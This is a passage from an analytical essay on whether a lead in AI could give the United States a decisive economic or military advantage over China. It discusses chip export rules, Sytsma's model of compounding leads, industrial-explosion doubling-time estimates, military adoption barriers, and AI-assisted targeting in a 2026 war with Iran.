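Two other routes don't depend on the leader's continued cooperation. One is theft, which Lifland and colleagues think China could probably manage. The other is open release. A developer that publishes its weights gives them to every country at once and cannot take them back. Mozilla noted in September that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

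### What the new chip rule may change

If two countries have the same model but one has five times as many chips, that country can run five times as many copies of the model as researchers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly for this reason, but Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips in data centers outside China.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The rule also extends license requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes some buyers headquartered in the United States.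 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the rule should stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote access.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to reach 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Raschka's method gives a rough estimate of how this would affect the gap. If every major release started 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and then fell another day behind each day, six-month intervals would produce an average lag of about five months and a peak of about eight. With 12-month intervals, the lag would average about eight months and peak at about 14.

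That calculation leaves out two opposing effects. A company short of chips would probably start further behind with each release, but another Chinese developer might release something better in the meantime. However, the shortage also affects other Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule and American companies' blocks on distillation were delaying GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes the two measures as a combined threat to the methods Chinese developers have relied on.

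These reports were published soon after the rule, so they mostly show what companies expect. The government could grant licenses generously, enforcement could be weak, and China could make more of its own chips. Still, the rule is a reason not to assume that a gap of three to seven months will last.

### A model of leads that grow or shrink

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma tries to work out when leads erode and when they compound. The paper models two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can. An economic advantage is decisive, in the paper's sense, if it compounds so that the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

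The model tracks three gaps between the economies. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive each worker is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labor each economy uses. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in chips, data centers and the power to run them. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means the economies are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

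Each gap changes every year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. The other symbols determine what happens to the lead afterward:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
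| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | about −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λ is negative, a gap closes unless something sustains it. At −0.14, for example, imitation would halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens by itself, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

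The first equation takes a minimum because an economy learns only from the AI it runs. If the leader wants to deploy far more AI than the follower but has only slightly more hardware, the hardware gap limits how much more AI it can run. The last term of the second equation then pulls the deployment gap back toward the hardware gap.

The income gap, Δy, depends on differences in technology, deployment and capital. If investment responds quickly, Δy is Δx + Δz, so a country with twice the technology and twice the deployment would have four times the income per person. If investment responds slowly, the same country would start with about 2.6 times the income per person and approach four times as it built up capital.

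### When the lead fades

When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades after the head start if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

A lead eventually disappears only if the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink when left alone, and fast enough to outweigh how much they widen each other. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/λz, where λz is the rate at which deployment gaps erode. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λx·λz). If this result is less than 1, the lead shrinks with each round and eventually disappears. If it is more than 1, the lead grows.

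Sytsma's "scaling wall" case easily meets the conditions. Both gaps erode at a rate of 0.25, while β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the erosion product is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and the feedback product is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Each pass through the feedback loop returns only 8 percent of the original gap, and before long the lead is halving about every four years.

The "development flywheel" case also assumes that leads erode quickly, at a rate of 0.2. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the erosion product is only 0.04, while the feedback product is 0.81. With plentiful hardware, a country that began with twice the technology and twice the deployment would have four times as much of each after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. The ratio squares every year because the equations make its logarithm grow exponentially. This happens without an intelligence explosion, since λx is negative.

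Hardware would run short long before then. When it does, and investment responds quickly, the main test becomes λx(λh + μ) > β·μ, so a lead grows only if income from AI pays for new hardware fast enough. Sytsma's four cases give these results:

| Case | Hardware plentiful: erosion vs. feedback | Hardware scarce: erosion vs. feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 vs. 0.005: fades | 0.06 vs. 0.0005: fades |
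| Stable gap | 0.0225 vs. 0.08: grows | 0.015 vs. 0.01: fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 vs. 0.81: grows | 0.02 vs. 0.09: grows |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 vs. 0.01: grows | 0.005 vs. 0.015: grows |

A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel, so the logarithm of the lead takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. In the "stable gap" case, the lead would grow without limit if hardware were plentiful, but with scarce hardware it shrinks, taking about 30 years to halve.

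In the model, the leader's advantage is limited only as long as the leader has little more hardware than the follower. Chip controls that widen the hardware gap would therefore weaken this limit on the United States' advantage as well as slow China.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from the ranges above. In each run, the leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and the model simulated the two economies over 20 years.

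In about 20 percent of runs the lead faded. In about half (2,024 runs), the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open that gap if the two countries started with equal incomes. In the remaining runs the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

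A longer head start tended to produce a larger lead but had little effect on whether the lead faded. With quick investment, 46 percent of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, and 62 percent did after a 24-month one. If the model is right, whether AI progress speeds up further progress matters more than whether the United States is three or seven months ahead of China.

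Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx, and these took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two reached it through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to expand. It resembles American chip controls, except that the country that is behind imposes them. At its most forceful, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5 percent of those with one. In the remaining explosion runs, it delayed the gap by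 an average of 1.3 years. Acting earlier raised the success rate in explosion runs to about 25 percent. The milder policy, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It prevented less than 1 percent of the hundredfold gaps in explosion runs and at most 19 percent in the others.

### How much the assumptions decide

The simulations chose λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50. A positive λx means that a technology lead reinforces itself, and it guarantees that the lead grows, whatever the other parameters are. About 62 percent of runs used a positive value, so the finding that most runs diverge is largely a result of the range Sytsma chose. Sytsma made the range wide to cover possibilities with no historical precedent, and warns against reading the results as forecasts.

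Readers with a different view of λx can still use the results. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. A reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that λx is positive would expect a hundredfold gap about 42 percent of the time. For a reader who puts that chance at 10 percent, the figure falls to about 13 percent.

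The upper end of the range for λx comes from this formula:

λx ≈ θ·s·(m − 1)·1.4

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software in logarithmic terms, based on a doubling time of six months. The speed-up, m, is how many times faster software improves once AI automates the research. Sytsma takes 4, from the middle of Eth and Davidson's range. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy (s = 0.5) and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after imitation (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.525, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

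With no speed-up, m is 1, so the bracket and the whole term are zero. Only ordinary imitation is left, which makes λx negative. A twofold speed-up gives about 0.18 and a threefold one 0.35. Estimates from late 2026 suggest that the speed-up in software progress at one leading company is roughly in that range. The guess about imitation matters just as much. If only a tenth of a fourfold speed-up remained after imitation, λx would be 0.21.

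A deeper problem is that the formula calculates how fast the leader pulls away, but the model uses the result as the rate at which the existing gap compounds. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. If the leader starts there and pulls away at a constant 0.5 a year, its technology is 33 times as good after five years. If the gap instead compounds at a rate of 0.5 a year, its technology is almost 200,000 times as good, before counting any help from deployment. To justify compounding, one would have to show that the speed-up keeps increasing as the lead grows, which a fixed speed-up of four does not show.

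The formula also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower automates its own seven months later, which is Epoch AI's average gap, and gets the same speed-up, the extra advantage stops growing. Seven months at 0.525 a year would make the leader's technology, relative to the follower's, about 36 percent better than it would otherwise have been. That could matter a great deal in some fields, but it is far less than a hundredfold advantage.

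Late intervention has little effect partly because the interventions Sytsma tried are small. Even the most forceful version of full-stack denial lowers λx by only 0.06. Positive values range up to 0.50, so this change could turn only about one in eight of them negative. A follower that stole the leader's best AI model would close most of the technology gap at once, though the gap could reopen if the leader still had more chips. Sytsma's model doesn't include such a theft. It also keeps the rate of imitation constant, although Sytsma acknowledges that followers might try harder as they fell further behind, which could keep the lead finite, though very large.

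The model does show that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion. More than two-fifths of the runs with a negative λx still diverged, although few did so quickly. Skeptics who argue only that rivals will imitate the leader need to explain why the leader would not use its income from AI to buy a growing advantage in hardware.

A large lead in income would not by itself amount to military dominance. Sytsma's model covers income, not coercion, and leaves open whether an economic advantage could become a political or military one. The example of North Korea gives reason to doubt that it could. The income figures are also per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If the United States were 100 times richer per person, its whole economy would be about 25 times as large as China's. For incomes to grow that fast, AI would have to replace human labor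 in factories, mines and construction as well as in offices, which would take an enormous number of robots.

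## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Major powers at war use up aircraft, missiles, drones and shells much faster than they build them in peacetime. A country with better AI would have to turn its lead into machines, unless it could win by hacking or threats alone. The dispute depends partly on how quickly it could do that. A lead of several months adds almost nothing to an arsenal if industry keeps growing by a few percent a year, but it could matter a great deal if robots can build factories that build more robots.

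Proponents call that second possibility an industrial explosion. They measure it by its doubling time, which is how long the number of robots or the output of factories takes to double. Whole economies have recently taken about 30 years to double.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The best-known account is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, who expect physical production to speed up in three stages.

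At first, AI improves products and production lines, and directs human workers step by step through jobs they never trained for. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise output about tenfold. That figure is hard to check because no economy has run like this. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more electricity, unless AI found ways to use much less of it per product.

Robots then replace the workers. A factory that needs no people can make the robots and machine tools for the next factory, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could double about once a year.

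Nanotechnology comes last, with tiny machines that would assemble products, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. Some bacteria copy themselves in under an hour, so fast replication is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build anything similar that makes missiles. If the lead in AI lasts only months, the robot factories matter more than nanotechnology.

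### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of robot factories in two ways. One compares what manufacturers produce with the capital they use:

growth rate ≈ value added per year / value of capital

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials, parts and energy it buys. Once robots do all the work, no value added has to go to wages, so in principle all of it can go into building more factories.

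American manufacturers produced value added of $2.68 trillion in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). They used fixed assets worth $5.46 trillion, according to official figures in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. Their annual value added was therefore about half (0.49) the value of their capital. Davidson and Hadshar give their figures in "bn", which looks like a slip for trillions but doesn't change the ratio. If manufacturers continuously reinvested all their value added, their capital would double in 0.69 / 0.49 = 1.4 years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling in one year would require about 40 percent more output from the same equipment, which running the factories day and night might provide.

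This method is crude. It ignores wear and tear, and it leaves out the mines, power plants and railways that would have to grow with the factories. Both omissions make growth look too fast. But the official figures for fixed assets include research and software, which robots would not have to build again, and this makes growth look too slow.

The other estimate uses the time a robot takes to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $60,000 and does one person's 2,000 hours of work a year at $30 an hour pays for itself in a year, and its owner can then buy a second one. The result depends heavily on the price and the hours. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour. Binder calculates that this robot pays for itself in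 six weeks.

An economy could not double in six weeks, because each new robot also needs a building, tools and electricity, and the value of its work would fall as robots became common. A short payback period mainly shows that investors would rush to build robots.

### The estimate from input-output tables

Binder's main estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. For a single industry that supplied all its own needs, the calculation would be:

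growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) / capital required

Suppose an industry needs 70 cents of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, and that producing it uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 8 cents of capital. The remaining 42 cents can go into new capital, so the industry can grow by 42/70, or 60 percent a year.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), does this for 398 American industries at once. It looks for the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes back into production:

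x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the inputs it uses up, D the capital it has to replace and K the capital it requires, while g is the growth rate. Binder holds technology fixed, except that robots and computers do all the work. These are the resulting doubling times, with each row adding something to the one above:

| What the model includes | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment used day and night |
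|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing power | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

So the figure of about one year describes an economy that reinvests everything. Binder expects competition to push countries in that direction. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce about twice as much after two years. Growth could be faster than the table shows, because American factories were designed around human workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that changing production methods to suit robots would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

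Binder's essay plays down how much growth depends on the cost of robots and chips, claiming that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. But in the technical series, the doubling time lengthens from 1.2 to 2.1 years when robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing power, assuming equipment is used as it is today.

Binder assumes that AI can do all the physical work, and so do Davidson and Hadshar, so their agreement is not evidence that it can. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The calculations do show that skeptics need a specific reason to think factories would multiply slowly even if robots can do the work.

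### What could slow it down

The most obvious reason is the economy's starting point. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output and construction almost 20 percent, compared with about 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that during the transition, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while machinery and metals would double within months because the country makes so little of them now. This matters for war because weapons are mostly metal and machinery, and a government could prioritize weapons production long before the whole economy had doubled.

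The number of suitable robots is also small. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2024, but most repeat motions that engineers programmed in advance. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In Binder's transition model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

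American statistics show no sign of an industrial explosion yet. Real manufacturing output rose by 0.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*. Output would have to grow by 19 percent a quarter to double every year. Investment in factory buildings nearly tripled from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then fell to $219 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. These figures don't refute the proponents, who expect the explosion only after AGI, but they show how much industry would have to accelerate.

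**Construction time.** Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they sit idle for about half the building time. Assuming that equipment runs day and night and deliveries add a short delay, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the economy could still double in 13 to 14 months if factories took one to two years to build. If they took four years, it could double in about a year and a half. Slow construction would matter more at the start, before a country could use any of its new factories.

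**Energy and minerals.** Lower-grade ore would slow growth only slightly, since mining is about 1 percent of output and Binder expects extracting most metals to require at most two or three times as much capital. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. In the model, relying on solar panels and batteries instead would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 to 18 months, not counting construction delays. Binder conceded in a reply to readers that the four hours of battery storage assumed in that case were not enough.

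Energy also limits how fast an economy can grow in the longer run. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about a week, however cheap everything else becomes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these numbers only as an illustration, and real panels take far longer than ten days.

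**Supply chains.** Readers of Binder's series thought cutting-edge chips were a more likely bottleneck than raw materials, because making them requires a complicated industry with long lead times. Binder was skeptical, since chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, but acknowledged in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the model might miss a chip shortage because it groups chips into a larger industry. The readers' objection seems strong to me, because a product that makes up a small share of spending can still hold back everything else if it has no substitute.

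**Dexterity.** Robots still handle objects less well than people do. Binder replies that people have handled radioactive material with clumsy remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. On this view, robots have mostly lacked a competent controller, which AGI would supply. Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This assumes the displaced workers could learn the task, which would be easier if it were packing boxes than if it were repairing precision machine tools.

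Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than those that did not. Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which might be 2030 or 2050. But a few years could decide which country gains the military advantage. If a country is seven months ahead in AI but takes a year longer than its rival to approve robot factories, the rival starts the industrial explosion first.

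### What a head start is worth

If two countries' industries grow equally fast, the leader's margin depends on how many doublings fit into its head start:

margin = starting ratio × 2^(head start / doubling time)

Two countries that start with equal industries have a starting ratio of 1, which gives these margins:

| Doubling time | 3-month head start | 7-month head start | 1-year head start | 2-year head start |
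|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 11 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A one-year head start gives the leader twice its rival's output if robots and factories double every year, and 64 times as much if they double every two months. The doubling time therefore matters as much as the lead in AI, and the first robot factories would probably take much longer than two months to double. With the present lead of three to seven months, yearly doubling would give the leader 20 to 50 percent more output, which would be useful in a long war but hardly decisive.

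These margins stay constant once both countries grow at the same rate. They widen only if the leader grows faster, for example by reinvesting more, as in Sytsma's hardware loop. The table also assumes that the rival does nothing to interrupt the leader's growth, although large factories and power plants are easy to spot from space and target with missiles.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

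Davidson argues that a country might not need to fight at all. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens if growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising as the economy gets bigger. The essay illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2, another with 1, and k is 0.05 a year. After five years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, and after nine years it is 11 times the size. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the process. If the process went on long enough, the leader would produce more than 99 percent of the world's output.

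Trade weakens the argument because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, noting that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, it would produce roughly 70 percent of world output.

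No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, and Davidson imagines that suddenly cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a country that expected its economy to double every year could recover quickly, or it could cut trade gradually.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Rivals can copy inventions, take apart exported robots and train their own AI on the leader's models. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, extend their controls on AI chips. That would make a coalition dominant, and its members might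 disagree about how to use their power.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson overestimated the spread of technology. The commenter argued that few people would know anything worth stealing once AI did all the sensitive research, and that a leader deep into an intelligence explosion should be much harder to hack. On that view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Those are big conditions, because other countries would have years to see what was happening.

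### When the AI leader is not the industrial leader

The country that builds AGI first may not build the most robots. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the US has a big lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. German workers might follow instructions from American AI to build robots with German machines, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany.

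China has the strongest starting position. It had more than two million industrial robots in operation in 2024 and installed over half of the world's new ones that year. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data for the input-output model, but expects China to grow somewhat faster than the United States because its economy relies more on labor.

A larger industrial base can cancel out a lead in AI. If the leader in AI starts with half its rival's industry and a seven-month head start, the formula above gives it a margin of 0.5 × 2^(7 / doubling time in months). They would be level if output doubled every seven months, but with yearly doubling the leader in AI would have only three-quarters of its rival's output.

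Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a state that lost the race to AGI could still win the industrial race, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage. Such governments can override local objections to new factories, and they can hold down consumption, which in Binder's model roughly halves the doubling time. But a country behind in AI would still have to develop, buy or steal AI good enough to run its robots.

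Forethought also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently also taken 30 years to double, but that growth came with new inventions. In Binder's model, output doubles without new technology, so a country with twice the output has twice as many of today's weapons rather than more advanced ones.

### Why weapons research may be slower than mathematics

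Proponents expect both more weapons and new kinds of weapons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and Aschenbrenner argues much the same in *Situational Awareness*.

AI's success in mathematics, where it had solved long-standing open problems by 2026, is only partial evidence for this. A failed proof wastes only computing time, whereas an engineer with a new missile has to build it, fly it, find out why it missed and build another. Some of those steps take the same amount of time however intelligent the engineer is.

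Suppose a weapon needs 20 rounds of development, each with two months of design and three months of building and testing. The program would take 100 months. If AI made the design work instant, the program would still take 60 months.

Proponents reply that AI would also change the experiments. Good simulations could rule out designs that would fail, and better-chosen tests could provide more information. If that cut the 20 rounds to eight, the program would take 24 months. Robot factories could shorten it further by building many prototypes at once.

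Simulation works best where scientists already understand the physics and have plenty of measurements. It works less well for predicting the noise in a particular stretch of ocean or how an enemy will jam a new sensor. Even a small amount of unavoidable testing limits the pace of research. Fitting a century of progress into five years requires research to go 20 times as fast. But if a tenth of the original time goes to tests that can't be shortened or run in parallel, research can speed up at most tenfold, and a century of progress would take at least ten years.

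Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher whom Patel interviewed, makes a broader version of this objection by comparing talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower grew enormously, but so did many other things the economy needed in order to change.

The delay would vary widely between weapons. Engineers can test new software for an existing drone in days, but testing a network of undersea sensors takes longer because it has to keep working through storms, corrosion and changing seasons. The first military gains from AGI would therefore probably come from better software and larger numbers of existing weapons.

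## How fast armed forces turn AI into fighting power

Better software does little for an army until soldiers trust it, units train with it and commanders change their plans to use it. Skeptics think armed forces do all this slowly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the speed of adoption depends on how much a military has to reorganize and on what it can afford. Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that a state's ability to spread a technology, not just invent it, determines whether the state gains a transformative military advantage.

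*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) builds on both ideas. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment and interviewed officials, manufacturers and people with experience of the war in Ukraine. The paper describes eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Its main example is autonomous drones, so some of the barriers are lower for software.

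### Why adoption is slow, and when it is fast

The US Army's experience with pairing helicopters and drones shows that a technology can work in combat without becoming routine. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairings routine, but it chose the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone that could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Units began going to war without their Shadows. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairings. The Army was still publishing papers praising the program in 2024, after announcing that it would end, and kept it until 2025.

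Procurement problems hindered Replicator, a 2023 program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The money came through the military services, which insisted on their usual contracts. One office managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition.

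But the delays vary enormously:

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| THAAD missile defense system | 16 years from contract to fielding |
| New US Army fitness test | 12 years from first work to final version |
| Fire Scout unmanned helicopter | 7 years from contract to clearance for operations |
| F-16 fighters for Ukraine | 15 months from agreement to first arrival, then months more to fly them consistently |
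| LUCAS attack drone | Less than a year from contract to combat |
| Ukrainian approval of a new drone | 1 to 2 years before 2022, now as little as 2 weeks |

Ukraine can approve drones in two weeks because it is fighting for survival and loses little when a cheap drone fails. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it," which an army cannot do with a missile defense system.

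Steckler expects that a total war with a country like China would quickly remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers, and would remove the cultural ones once units started losing. But the United States would still be unable to make some batteries and components, and reorganizing units around new weapons would still be complicated. Rushing weapons into use can also be dangerous. In World War II the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it finished testing the plane, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

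### What AI did in the war with Iran

The first large test of AI in American operations came on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports to find and rank targets. An official cited by Steckler said image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people did work that took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

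American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could have processed all 13,000 in under three days. Something else must have limited the pace for most of the campaign, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or of targets worth hitting. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Target processing became at least 50 times as fast, but the military effect did not increase nearly as much.

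It did not end the war either. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Steckler also finds that AI made the strikes faster and larger but did not bring strategic success. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the war as another failure of strategic air power.

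American commanders judge the campaign more favorably. Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan says AI also had a benefit unrelated to bombing more targets, cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That probably saved lives. But Iran's continuing attacks make it hard to believe that the campaign achieved as much as Cooper claims.

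Speed also made errors harder to catch. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor counts 156 dead, 120 of them children; other reports put the toll above 175. Journalists blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said such disasters often begin with unquestioned assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing practice can make the same errors faster.

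The war is better evidence about what air strikes can achieve than about how slowly armies adopt AI. The United States already had far better forces than Iran, so a lack of technology does not explain the result. The war partly supports the proponents on adoption, because staff took up a new AI model and used it heavily in combat. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Maven's users processed about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) in a day at the peak. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the biggest worry had shifted from the enemy to whether the department could supply enough computing power.

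### How NATO adopted Maven

The Pentagon first used Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video from Somalia, but special operators found it useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. Even after they began to find it helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong. By 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to Stanley, who is quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

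NATO moved much faster. It completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System on March 25, 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), and the system reached "full technical operational capability" 15 months later, on June 22, 2026, according to NATO (2026). SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes an eight-person team that reached milestones in days or weeks and now serves more than 10,000 users. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that the alliance deployed over 50 applications on the system during 2025.

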